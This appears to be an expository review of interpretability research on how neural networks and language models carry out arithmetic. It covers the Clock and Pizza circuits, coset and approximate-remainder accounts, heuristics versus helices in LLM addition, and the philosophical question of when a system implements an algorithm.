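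They also used the account to study training, by measuring how well the network would do with only its five final frequencies. They found that the circuit formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, while the network still got most new sums wrong. Its accuracy on new sums improved suddenly only when training removed the weights that had memorized examples.

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers that add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. The other had attention fixed to weight all positions equally, so its attention could add the two inputs' vectors but not multiply them. The Pizza's extra factor makes the right answer's logit depend on the difference between the inputs. Zhong and colleagues tested for this dependence with a measure called distance irrelevance, which should be low for a Pizza and high for a Clock. It was 0.17 for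 the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention.

They then removed all but one circle from the fixed-attention network's number vectors. Its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed when the inputs differed by certain amounts, as the Pizza account predicts. With three circles it got 91.4% right, while the network with ordinary attention got 100%. The fixed-attention network also had three extra circles on which nearly opposite inputs became neighbours, and with all six it reached 100%.

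When Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the attention they fixed, networks changed fairly sharply from one type to the other, with some possible hybrids in between. Many networks fit neither type. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test for whether the vectors representing the numbers formed circles. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the researchers did not explain most of those.

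Zhong and colleagues define a Pizza by the extra factor in its output, not by the steps that produce it. They confirmed that the MLP doubles the angle by running it on every input, which doesn't explain how it does so. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains the doubling as numerical integration, meaning that the network approximates an integral by adding up many samples. In simplified form, each neuron has its own offset φ and computes

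ReLU(cos(A + φ) + cos(B + φ)),

and its output weight for the candidate answer is cos(C + 2φ). With many neurons whose offsets are spread evenly around the circle, the total is proportional to the Pizza's score.

A small change to these neurons produces the Clock's score instead. If each neuron has two unrelated offsets, φ for one input and ψ for the other, and an output weight of cos(C + φ + ψ), the Pizza's extra factor averages out over the neurons. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network built this way, with random offsets, is almost certain to give the right answer if it has enough neurons. This network has no attention and no separate step that multiplies sines and cosines. A Clock-like output is therefore weak evidence that a network follows the Clock's steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues more generally that a network need not carry out the trigonometric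 formula literally, even if researchers find quantities in it that resemble parts of the formula.

### A similar dispute about shuffles

Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda had meanwhile extended the Clock to other tasks. One was to find the single shuffle of a few cards that gives the same result as two shuffles done in a row. With five cards, there are 120 possible shuffles. They proposed that a network represents each shuffle as a matrix and multiplies the matrices, much as the Clock combines rotations.

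In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on the same task but concluded that it uses cosets. These are sets of shuffles that have something in common, such as moving the card in place 5 to place 1.

To see how a neuron can detect this coset, suppose the first shuffle moves the card in place 5 to place j, and the second moves the card in place k to place 1. The combined shuffle moves the card from place 5 to place 1 only if j = k. The neuron adds two numbers:

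| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number for j | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Number for k | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The sum is zero only if the places match. Neurons for other pairs of places work the same way, and together they are enough to identify the combined shuffle.

ReLU turns negative sums into zero, which makes them look like matches, so the network needs other neurons with the signs reversed to catch these cases. Stander and colleagues therefore expected that replacing ReLU with an absolute value would help. When they tried this on 128 networks, accuracy stayed essentially perfect and the loss fell. Reversing the sign of one input reduced accuracy to zero, but reversing both did no harm. The matrix account gives no reason to expect the improvement from the absolute value. They also found that most of the evidence for the matrix account fitted the coset account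 equally well, and they couldn't reproduce the rest.

But the two accounts were closer than they seemed. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both had missed. The matrices from the earlier account do play a part, but they only rearrange the members of a small set of vectors stored in the weights.

Wu and colleagues tested explanations by writing a program that uses an explanation and the network's weights to calculate a minimum accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. A wrong explanation can make this guarantee low but not false. For shuffles of five items, their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, and the program ran three times as fast as testing every input. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. This demanding test shows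 that an explanation can fit many observations and still omit something the network needs. The lower guarantees for the remaining networks could mean that the new explanation is also incomplete, or only that the proof method underestimates their accuracy.

### One algorithm for all of them?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock, the Pizza and the coset circuits are versions of one algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

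The exact theorem applies when n is a product of numbers with no common factors, such as 12 = 3 × 4. We can then find 5 + 9 (mod 12) by adding remainders. When divided by 3, the numbers 5 and 9 leave remainders of 2 and 0, which add to 2, so the answer must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. When divided by 4, they both leave 1, which again gives a total of 2, so the answer must be 2, 6 or 10. The answer is 2, the only number on both lists.

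These lists are cosets, and a circle can represent them. At frequency 4, the numbers 2, 5, 8 and 11 land on the same point. A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors, so no two numbers share a point, but some still end up close together. At frequency 17, numbers that differ by 7 are neighbours, because 7 × 17 = 119, which is two full rounds of 59 plus 1. Activity in a neuron that responds to the region around 0 is therefore evidence that the answer is a number such as 45, 52, 0, 7 or 14. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. Each frequency provides evidence for a different group, and the right answer is the number that belongs to every group.

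They proved that the number of frequencies needed grows no faster than the logarithm of n. Their theorem implies that with n = 59, five random frequencies have at least a 90% chance of giving the right answer a lead of a tenth of the maximum score. With n = 3,481, which is 59 squared, eight are enough. The number of frequencies in trained Clocks, Pizzas and plain MLPs also grew roughly logarithmically.

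McCracken and colleagues found that most first-layer neurons in their networks add a wave that depends on one input to a wave that depends on the other. Products of waves, which Nanda and colleagues had fitted to neurons, became important only in later layers. With n = 66, networks preferred frequencies that divide 66 and so produce exact cosets. This is good evidence that exact and approximate cosets play the same role. The extension to shuffles is more speculative, since McCracken and colleagues didn't test the many kinds of group that lie between modular addition and shuffles.

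Other researchers have found the same waves in different networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports them in models that receive pictures of two numbers and generate a picture of the sum. *Assign and Add* (2026) studied a transformer trained on a task that includes modular addition as one step, and found a neuron in it that almost perfectly matches the theoretical pattern. Researchers have also proposed a version of the Clock for ordinary addition in language models.

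*Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) suggests why circles are so common. To keep 97 possible answers as far apart as possible, a network would need 96 dimensions. A circle needs only two and separates the answers nearly as well, so training that penalizes large weights favors it. The result isn't inevitable, since *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network with only one neuron doesn't always settle on a single frequency. More importantly, networks that use circles can still follow different procedures. The Clock and the Pizza both begin with circles but differ in their later steps.

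### Do Clock networks really add angles?

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) directly examined what comes after the circles. They grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency and studied the shape that each group's inputs form across all pairs of numbers. If every neuron uses the same offset for both inputs, the shape is a disc made of the sums of the two points, which is where the Pizza starts. If the offsets are unrelated, the shape is a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps the positions of both inputs separate. If the Clock's account of attention were right, the shape would be a circle.

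They trained 703 networks of each of four types for n = 59. Both kinds of transformer mostly produced discs, and so did an MLP that receives the sum of the two number vectors. An MLP that receives the vectors side by side produced a torus. They also found a disc in the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in these networks.

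This is strong evidence against the idea that attention does all the multiplication, but the claim that the networks use "the same algorithm" is a little stronger than the data support. Some neurons in the transformers with ordinary attention already contain a wave that depends on the sum of the inputs, so attention does some of the multiplication. Zhong and colleagues also measured whether the output responds in the same way to small changes in either input's vector, as it should if the network uses only their sum. On that measure, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' own statistics show a very strong difference between the two kinds of transformer, although some individual networks overlap.

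They also suggest that all four types of network, including the one with the torus, compute the same map from a torus to a circle through different intermediate shapes. But that map is modular addition, so any network that represents its inputs and answers on circles and adds correctly must compute it. Marr would normally have said that two networks use different algorithms if they compute the same function through different intermediate representations. The claim of a single algorithm is more convincing for the two transformers, because their intermediate shapes are also nearly the same.

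### What could settle it

The three descriptions make different commitments:

| | Clock | Pizza | Approximate remainder theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| First combination of the inputs | A point at the sum of the angles | The average of the two points | Not specified |
| Inputs nearly opposite on one circle | No effect | That circle's scores are close to zero | Not specified |
| Number of frequencies | Not specified | Not specified | Grows with log n |

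Marr's favourite kind of evidence was errors, but fully trained networks make almost none on this task, so researchers have to cause them. Zhong and colleagues did this by removing circles, and their two networks then failed in different ways. That is a good reason to say the two used different procedures. The intermediate quantities are evidence against this, since both kinds of transformer mostly begin by adding points.

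The number of frequencies gives another way to group the networks. Clocks and Pizzas both use a handful, while a one-layer MLP without a trainable table of number vectors uses nearly all the available frequencies, of which there are 29 when n = 59. McCracken and colleagues don't know why, and they leave open whether such a network learns something significantly different. Computer scientists often judge algorithms by how the resources they use grow with the size of the problem. By that standard, the main division might be between this MLP and the other two, rather than between the Clock and the Pizza.

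How well a formula fits a network's output is weak evidence of which algorithm the network uses. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that Clock formulas explain 81% of the variance in an artificial Pizza's output, and Pizza formulas explain 81% of an artificial Clock's. A better test is how much more variance the Pizza formulas explain when added to the Clock formulas. They explained another 19 percentage points for an artificial Pizza, but at most 0.12 points for the trained networks in that study. Those networks therefore have Clock-like outputs, though neurons with unrelated offsets could produce the same pattern.

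So part of the disagreement is about facts, such as what attention computes, and further experiments can resolve it. The rest is about how much two procedures may differ before they count as two algorithms. McCracken and colleagues compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs for breadth-first search, which explores a network of links by visiting all the nearest points first. The programs may store the list of points differently and compile to very different machine code, but programmers would say both use breadth-first search. Zhong and colleagues count averaging points and adding angles as different algorithms because they need different operations and fail on different inputs. Both choices are reasonable, as with the two versions of Euclid's method. Whether a single network can have several equally good explanations is a separate question.

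In an appendix, McCracken and colleagues place their shared description at Marr's computational level. That seems too high, because a table listing all 12,769 answers for n = 113 would compute the same function without frequencies or cosets. The approximate remainder theorem rules out such a table, so it belongs at the algorithmic level, above the more specific procedures that carry it out.

The more general description applies to more networks but predicts less about each one. Suppose an engineer rounds a network's weights and wants to know which sums are most likely to go wrong. In a Pizza network, these are the sums whose inputs are nearly opposite on several of its circles, because the correct answer's lead over the other answers is smallest there. The approximate remainder theorem doesn't identify these sums, because it also applies to networks without this weakness.

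## Do language models compute by bags of heuristics or by compact algorithms?

The small networks were trained only on modular addition. A language model learns to add as a minor part of predicting text, and it may have seen a particular sum thousands of times or never. It could have memorized the common sums, learned a compact algorithm (a short general procedure, like carrying, that covers every sum), or picked up many narrow rules that each help with some sums and whose contributions it adds up in no particular order. Researchers call this last possibility a bag of heuristics.

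### How Llama 3 subtracts 68 from 226

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models do arithmetic: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and the versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They used short problems such as "226 - 68 =", with the four basic operations and numbers from 0 to 300. Llama 3 has a single token for each number up to about 1,000, so it receives 226 as one symbol rather than three digits, and has to produce 158 the same way. The details below are for the smaller Llama, and the other models gave similar results.

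Activation patching showed how information moves through the model. The first MLP adds information about each number to that number's vector. For example, one of its neurons responds to numbers above 100, and another to numbers that end in 8. Three attention heads then copy the first number, the minus sign and the second number to the last position in the text, where the MLPs in the second half of the model compute the answer. A simple classifier could read the answer from the model's activations only at layer 16 of 32 and later.

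This circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96, with 0.90 for multiplication and 0.96 to 0.98 for the other three operations. Faithfulness here compares the right answer's logit with the largest logit of any token, so a circuit scores 1 on a problem only if the right answer has the highest logit. An average of 0.96 could mean a few bad mistakes or a larger number of near misses. Researchers used a different score for the circuit that completes "John gave a drink to".

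The circuit needs only a small part of each MLP. When Nikankin and colleagues kept the 200 most important neurons in each of the later layers, about 1.5% of the total, and set the others to their average values, faithfulness stayed high. They had to select the neurons separately for each operation, and the selections for any two operations shared only about half their neurons.

The researchers then plotted how strongly each important neuron responds to every pair of numbers. One neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a remainder, to a pattern of digits, or to two equal numbers. Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers, for example when the first is even, mostly pass information to later layers instead of directly raising an answer's logit.

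No single neuron picks out 158, but a few rules together can. Suppose the model had only three: the real one for answers from 150 to 180, and two invented ones of the same general types, for answers that end in 8 and answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. If each rule gives one vote to every number that satisfies it, 158 wins:

| Candidate | From 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 | Votes |
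|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | no | yes | no | 1 |
| 155 | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| 158 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 168 | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| 178 | yes | yes | no | 2 |

The model has thousands of such neurons, and they contribute different amounts, but the principle is the same. It resembles the approximate remainder theorem for modular addition.

### How good is the evidence for the bag?

A program matched 91% of the top 3,200 neurons for each operation to at least one rule. If a rule covered 500 problems, for example, the program took the 500 problems to which the neuron contributed most and accepted the match if the rule covered more than 60% of them. This test is fairly lenient. A neuron labeled "answer from 150 to 180" may do much that the label leaves out, and the program had many ranges, remainders and digit patterns to choose from.

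Two ablation experiments provide better evidence. In the first, Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for one rule and tested the model on problems that fit the rule and problems that don't. Accuracy on the problems that fit fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it usually fell less on the others. Nikankin and colleagues found that accuracy didn't fall further because some neurons don't respond to every problem that fits their rule, and because every problem fits several rules, so the remaining neurons still push towards the right answer.

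In the second experiment, they took a single problem, identified the rules that applied to it, and removed the neurons that best matched those rules. This lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons for rules that didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer this way brought accuracy close to zero. The labels may be imprecise, but they are good enough to predict which neurons a particular subtraction depends on.

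The researchers also compared 50 problems the model got right with 50 it got wrong, to test whether it failed because no rules covered a problem or because the rules that covered it were too weak. On average, more neurons applied to the failed problems than to the successful ones, which counts against the first explanation. The neurons' total contribution to the right answer was slightly lower on the failed problems, which fits the second. But the difference was small, so we still can't explain very well why the model fails on one subtraction and not on a similar one.

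Pythia accumulated its heuristics gradually during training. At each stage the researchers examined, the heuristics that survived to the end already accounted for most of the model's performance, and there was no sign of an earlier method that the heuristics had replaced. Some small networks, by contrast, first memorize their examples and later switch to a general method.

Nikankin and colleagues caution that they may have imposed human categories on the model, because they defined the types of rule by looking for patterns that people recognize. They add that a model that receives numbers as separate digits might use a different method, since carrying depends on having those digits.

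### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) came to a very different conclusion about almost the same models. They studied three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" found that the models it studied store a number as a point on a kind of helix, a curve that goes round as it moves forward. The position along the helix represents the number's size, and four circles represent its position in cycles of 2, 5, 10 and 100. This takes nine values, one for the size and a cosine and a sine for each circle. On the circle of period 10, for example, 37 is seven tenths of the way round, at 252 degrees, and 25 is halfway round, at 180 degrees. Adding the angles to find 37 + 25 gives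 432 degrees, which is a full turn plus 72 degrees, the position of numbers that end in 2. The circle of period 100 puts the sum at 62 hundredths of a turn. This circle alone could determine the last two digits if the model were perfectly precise, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error could give the wrong digit.

To test whether the models use this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and inserted an artificial helix point for the right one. In the best layer, this raised the right answer's logit by 7.21. Inserting the real activations raised it by 8.34, so the helix's nine values had most of the effect of the full activations. The helix worked less well for dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, where it did worse than a general-purpose summary of the same activations. This suggests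 that GPT-J also stores other information about numbers.

According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J adds two numbers in four steps. It represents each number as a point on a helix. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy these points to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce the helix point for the sum, and later MLPs turn that point into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock, after the method of adding angles that researchers had proposed for modular addition.

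Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate how the MLPs carry out the third step, which is the important one. They suspect that the model uses the trigonometric formulas for adding angles. But the small networks for modular addition can put the sum on a circle without using those formulas, so finding a helix point for the sum doesn't establish the Clock. The evidence was also weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, where the sum's helix point had less effect on the answer. They acknowledge that the Clock could be one of several methods the models use together.

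### Rough size and last digit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) describe two parallel paths that a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, uses for addition. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates that the answer is around 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5.

A rough estimate and the last digit are enough to get the right answer without carrying. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the estimate only has to be within about five of the sum. If the sum is between 88 and 97 and ends in 5, it must be 95.

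Ameisen and colleagues sort the features involved in addition into three groups by what they do. Some respond to a property of one input. Others act like entries in a lookup table, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The third group represents properties of the sum, which can be as vague as "about 92" or as specific as a last digit.

Goodfire, an interpretability research company, reports something similar in a model answering a question about months. The model does the addition on several circles at once. For 6 + 8, the circle of period 5 adds 1 and 3 to get 4, and the circle of period 10 wraps 14 round to 4. Goodfire supports this by artificially strengthening the circles and observing the effect on the model. But circles of period 2, 5 and 10 can't distinguish 14 from 4 or 24, so the model also needs information about the sum's approximate size, which the other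 path provides in Claude.

### Do the findings about addition conflict?

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Kantamneni and Tegmark described each important neuron's input as a sum of waves that depend on the first number, the second number and their sum. If a neuron's main wave has period 10 and peaks when the sum ends in 2, Nikankin and colleagues' program might well label it "answer ends in 2". A wave of period 2 gives the rule "answer is even". A wave of period 100 is high for about half of each hundred, so over a limited set of sums it can look like a rule that the answer falls in a certain range. The same neuron can therefore be described as part of an algorithm that uses helices or as one of many heuristics.

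The ablation experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations either, because even in a network that added numbers using a helix, removing the neurons that respond to sums ending in 2 would mainly hurt performance on those sums.

Researchers still disagree somewhat about how regular the whole collection is. Nikankin and colleagues knew of earlier work on waves in number representations, but considered the waves only part of a more complex mechanism. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's important neurons with the waves they had fitted, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. So the waves describe much of what these neurons do, but a substantial part doesn't fit the pattern.

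Marr would have looked at the errors. A machine that drops the carry answers 52 for 37 + 25. A bag of heuristics would give the same answer if its range rules were slightly off but its last-digit rules were right, and so would a helix if its size were imprecise but its circle of period 10 were accurate. We would need many errors to tell these accounts apart. Dropped carries make answers too low, and only when the last digits add up to ten or more. If the size is imprecise, the model should answer 72 about as often as 52, and should make the same kind of mistake on 31 + 25, which has no carry. Errors could therefore rule out carrying fairly easily, but they are much less useful for distinguishing a bag of heuristics from a helix.

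### Is 110 cm longer than 1.2 m?

For comparing quantities, there is an obvious compact algorithm: convert both to the same unit and see which number is larger. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested whether models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families do this. They measured how close each comparison is with logarithms to base 10:

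margin = (log 110 − log 1.2) + (log 0.01 − log 1) ≈ 1.96 − 2 = −0.04

The first bracket compares the numbers and the second compares the units, in metres. The margin is negative, so 110 cm is shorter, but only slightly. Models of all sizes were accurate when the margin was large and made many more mistakes when it was close to zero.

The mistakes followed a pattern. Sasaki and colleagues tried to predict how strongly a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters preferred one length over the other. In close comparisons, where one length is at most about 1.6 times the other, the true margin explained only 2% of the variation in the model's preferences, and a representation of both lengths on a common scale explained about 4%. Two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76%. Over all comparisons, the true margin explained 69% and the crude cues explained 82%.

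The researchers also looked for parts of the activations that correspond to the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units. Swapping these parts between two questions changed the model's answer in the expected way more reliably than swapping parts that correspond to the two converted lengths.

A model that represented both differences exactly and added them would be using a compact algorithm, and the equation shows that it would always be right without converting units. The swapping experiment fits this algorithm just as well, because Sasaki and colleagues used the same equation to calculate the expected answer. The evidence for heuristics comes from the predictions, which suggest that the model relies mainly on the direction of each difference and much less on its exact size.

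Sasaki and colleagues define a heuristic as a cue that sometimes gives the wrong answer when used alone. This definition is reasonable but very broad. It covers the last column in ordinary addition, which can't determine a sum alone, yet nobody would call addition with carrying a bag of heuristics. Whether a procedure made of partial cues is exact depends on how it combines them. The researchers accept that the same model may use both heuristics and exact calculation.

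### Heuristics inside a world model

A network can also use heuristics to compute something that looks like part of a compact algorithm. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The network receives only lists of moves, not the state of the board.

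*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reviews the evidence that Othello-GPT keeps track of the board. Simple classifiers can detect from its activations whether each square is empty, belongs to the player about to move, or belongs to the opponent. When researchers change this internal board, the network predicts moves that are legal on the changed board. The network seems to work out the position and then find the legal moves, which sounds like a compact algorithm.

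In 2024, interpretability researchers found that Othello-GPT uses many local rules to work out the position. For example, when a player moves to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts its estimates for B4, C4 and D4 towards the opponent. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct its errors. In the second half of the network, hundreds of neurons each respond to arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. The researchers' best guess was that the whole method is a bag of independent heuristics, although they couldn't rule out a compact algorithm alongside it.

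Othello-GPT's architecture may allow few alternatives to heuristics. Finding the board position by replaying the game and flipping the discs after every move can take 60 sequential steps, and the network has only eight layers. It therefore has to process many moves and squares at once, and one way to do that is to apply rules that are usually right and correct their errors later.

Othello-GPT can be described at roughly two levels. At the upper level, it computes the state of the board and then the legal moves. At the lower level, it does both with local rules. The upper description is only approximate, because the network relies less on its internal board near the end of a game. Researchers suspect that simpler shortcuts are good enough by then.

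*Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (Varadi, Marosi and Antal, 2025) reports a similar mixture in a transformer that writes chemical structures as text. Using the transformer's activations, a classifier could predict with 99% accuracy how many more bonds an atom can form. The notation uses matching digits to mark where a ring of atoms opens and closes, and one attention head looks back to the opening digit. When the researchers removed this head, about 80% of the molecules were valid, compared with about 90% when they removed a random head. When they removed another head, which hardly looks at the opening digit, only 25% were valid. Varadi and colleagues suggest that the first head tracks the state of the molecule while the other applies a heuristic. They haven't identified the heuristic, so this is more of a hypothesis than a finding.

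### When the best method is statistical

Addition has one right answer, but language models mostly make predictions under uncertainty. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied a simple case, the hidden Markov model, which is a random process whose hidden state changes from step to step and influences a visible symbol. For example, the state could be the weather, and the symbol whether a neighbour carries an umbrella. The best way to predict whether the neighbour will carry one tomorrow is to keep a running estimate of the weather and update it every day. A cruder way is to look only at the last few days.

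Dai and colleagues gave sequences from 75 such processes to 12 openly available models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. As the sequences got longer, the models' predictions generally approached the best possible ones. The researchers also compared the models with several known algorithms, but none matched the models' predictions on all processes and sequence lengths.

They then patched the activations of one model, Qwen3-1.7B, to test which algorithm's intermediate results it uses. On a process that changes slowly and emits unreliable symbols, inserting an estimate based only on the latest symbol had almost no effect, while inserting one based on a weighted combination of recent symbols had a strong effect. On a process where each symbol nearly gives away the hidden state, both estimates had an effect.

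Dai and colleagues conclude that the model uses different representations for different processes. They may be right, but a model that always combined several recent symbols could produce both results, because all the candidate algorithms make nearly the same predictions on the second process. Combining several recent symbols was also the most effective method overall, and Dai and colleagues think the models rely on such approximations rather than on the best possible method.

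The experiment also suggests that a classifier can find an algorithm's intermediate result in a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that result. A classifier could already recover the best estimate of the hidden state from activations in the earliest layers, but replacing those activations didn't change the model's prediction as expected.

A compact algorithm can be a rough approximation. For example, a weighted combination of recent symbols is compact because it applies one formula at every position, but it isn't exact. A long list of rules can be completely accurate if it covers every case.

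### Is a bag of heuristics an algorithm?

A bag of heuristics is an algorithm by the usual definitions. The model checks which rules apply, adds up their contributions and picks the token with the highest total. These steps are precise and finite, and a person could carry them out on paper. The order of the rules within a layer doesn't matter, but Moschovakis's definition of an algorithm doesn't require an order. When Nikankin and colleagues contrast heuristics with algorithms, they use "algorithm" to mean a robust, general procedure like the one children learn for addition. We can compare the two by length, coverage and how they fail on new inputs.

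A table of all sums of two numbers from 0 to 300 has 301 × 301 = 90,601 entries. Llama 3 8B uses about 3,200 important neurons for addition in its later layers, or one for every 28 sums. If we count each neuron as one rule, that is much shorter than the table. The school method is far shorter than either, with 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying.

A description based on the helix can still be long. Kantamneni and Tegmark's four steps fit in a few sentences, but their formula for the individual neurons has 27 adjustable parameters per neuron. That is about 124,000 parameters across 4,587 neurons, for a task with 10,000 possible questions. The four steps describe the layers as a whole and leave out most of how the neurons carry them out.

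A short recipe can generate a long list of rules. Some computer chips add all the binary digits of two numbers at the same time, instead of working from right to left. For each column, the chip uses rules of the form "a carry arrives here if some column to the right produces one and every column in between passes it on". An engineer can write a short program that generates the wiring for any number of digits, and most people would say that the chip follows a compact algorithm, though someone who saw only the wiring might take it for a mass of unrelated local rules. To learn whether a language model's heuristics are like this, researchers would have to find a recipe that predicts which rules the model has. So far they have found types of rule and common wave patterns, which are only a start toward such a recipe.

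The school method also works for numbers of any length. A rule for answers between 150 and 180 doesn't apply to 1,158, and Llama 3 has no single token for that number, so it would need a further procedure to combine several tokens. The helix method would need one too, and Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that a model such as Gemma 2 9B, which tokenizes each digit separately, must add in a somewhat different way.

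We would expect a compact algorithm to succeed or fail systematically on new inputs, because it applies the same steps to every input. A bag of heuristics can be accurate on one sum and inaccurate on a similar one. But heuristics can also generalize well. Beckmann and Queloz describe a test in which researchers trained Othello-GPT without any games that began with a particular move, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. The network still predicted legal moves in those games. Its local rules apply to any position with the right arrangement of discs, including positions that weren't in its training data. Generalizing seems harder in arithmetic, because no single heuristic is likely to work for all answers.

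Claude 3.5 Haiku's two-path method for addition falls somewhere in between. The model estimates the sum to within about five, looks up the last digit, and chooses the number that fits both. This procedure is short and works for every sum the model can estimate that closely, so it counts as a compact algorithm. But the estimate seems to come from many overlapping features for approximate values, which look much more like a bag of heuristics. As in Othello-GPT, the upper level is compact and the lower level consists of heuristics.

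### How far does the evidence reach?

Each of these language-model studies covers only a few models and a narrow set of inputs:

| Source | Models | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and 70B | The four operations on numbers from 0 to 300 |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Mainly sums of numbers from 0 to 99 |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Short sums such as 36 + 59 |
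| Sasaki and colleagues | Qwen3 with 4 to 14 billion parameters, Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion | Pairs of lengths or masses |
| Dai and colleagues | 12 open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters | Sequences from 75 random processes |

GPT-J dates from 2021 and Pythia from 2023. Even the newer models in the table are small compared with the leading systems of late 2026. All the internal experiments also concern a single forward pass, before the model has written any intermediate steps.

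Language models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, as Keller and Eisenmann note, and the best current systems prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. These results don't show how a forward pass works, because many different internal methods could produce the same correct proof. Such systems also write long chains of intermediate results. A model that writes out an addition column by column only has to add single digits in each pass, which a fairly crude set of heuristics can do reliably. The compact algorithm would then be in the text, while the forward passes that produce it could still work by heuristics. Sasaki and colleagues saw something like this in a version of Qwen3 that reasons in writing before it answers. It often converted the units explicitly, although on easy questions it sometimes only wrote that one quantity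 was clearly larger.

A model's description of its own method isn't reliable evidence either. Anthropic reports that when users ask Claude how it added 36 and 59, it describes adding the last digits and carrying the 1.

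## When does a network count as implementing an algorithm?

The claim that a network adds angles or carries digits is a claim that it implements a particular algorithm. Correct answers alone don't establish this, because it also depends on what happens inside the network. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s, mostly about brains and computers, over what must be true of a system's internal workings for it to implement an algorithm. People who study neural networks now face the same problem.

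### The rock that computes

A simple answer is that a system implements a computation as long as we can match its states to the computation's states, so that whenever the computation goes from one state to another, the system goes between the matching states. In a mechanical cash register, for example, each position of a wheel stands for a digit, and the wheels turn as the rules of addition require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* calls this the "simple mapping account" and traces it to papers by the philosopher Hilary Putnam.

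This condition is very easy to satisfy. The encyclopedia gives the example of a rock whose temperature rises in the morning sun from T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If T and T+2 stand for 0, and T+1 and T+3 stand for 1, the rock goes through 0, 1, 0, 1 and therefore implements a machine that alternates between 0 and 1.

In 1988 Putnam turned this into a general argument against his earlier view. David Chalmers sets out the argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). Putnam assumed that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. A rock therefore goes through seven different groups of states in the seven minutes after noon. To make it implement a machine that goes through ABABABA, we let A stand for "group 1, 3, 5 or 7" and B for "group 2, 4 or 6". The same method works for any machine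 with a finite number of states and no input, since we can write down the machine's sequence first and label the rock's states to match. According to Shagrir, John Searle argued similarly that the wall behind him implemented the word processor WordStar.

If Putnam and Searle were right, a network could implement addition by carrying digits, but a rock would implement it in the same sense.

### Chalmers's reply

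Chalmers objected that Putnam's labels fit only what the rock happened to do. A cash register that gets 62 for 37 + 25 implements addition partly because it would have got 63 if the cashier had entered 38 instead of 37. But if a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a state that has no label. The machine may also have rules that don't come up in a particular run, such as "C leads to D". Putnam's method doesn't assign any of the rock's states to C, so nothing ensures that the rock would follow this rule. Some people also object that "group 1, 3, 5 or 7" isn't a natural state of a rock, but Chalmers didn't rely on this because he saw no objective way to separate natural states from unnatural ones.

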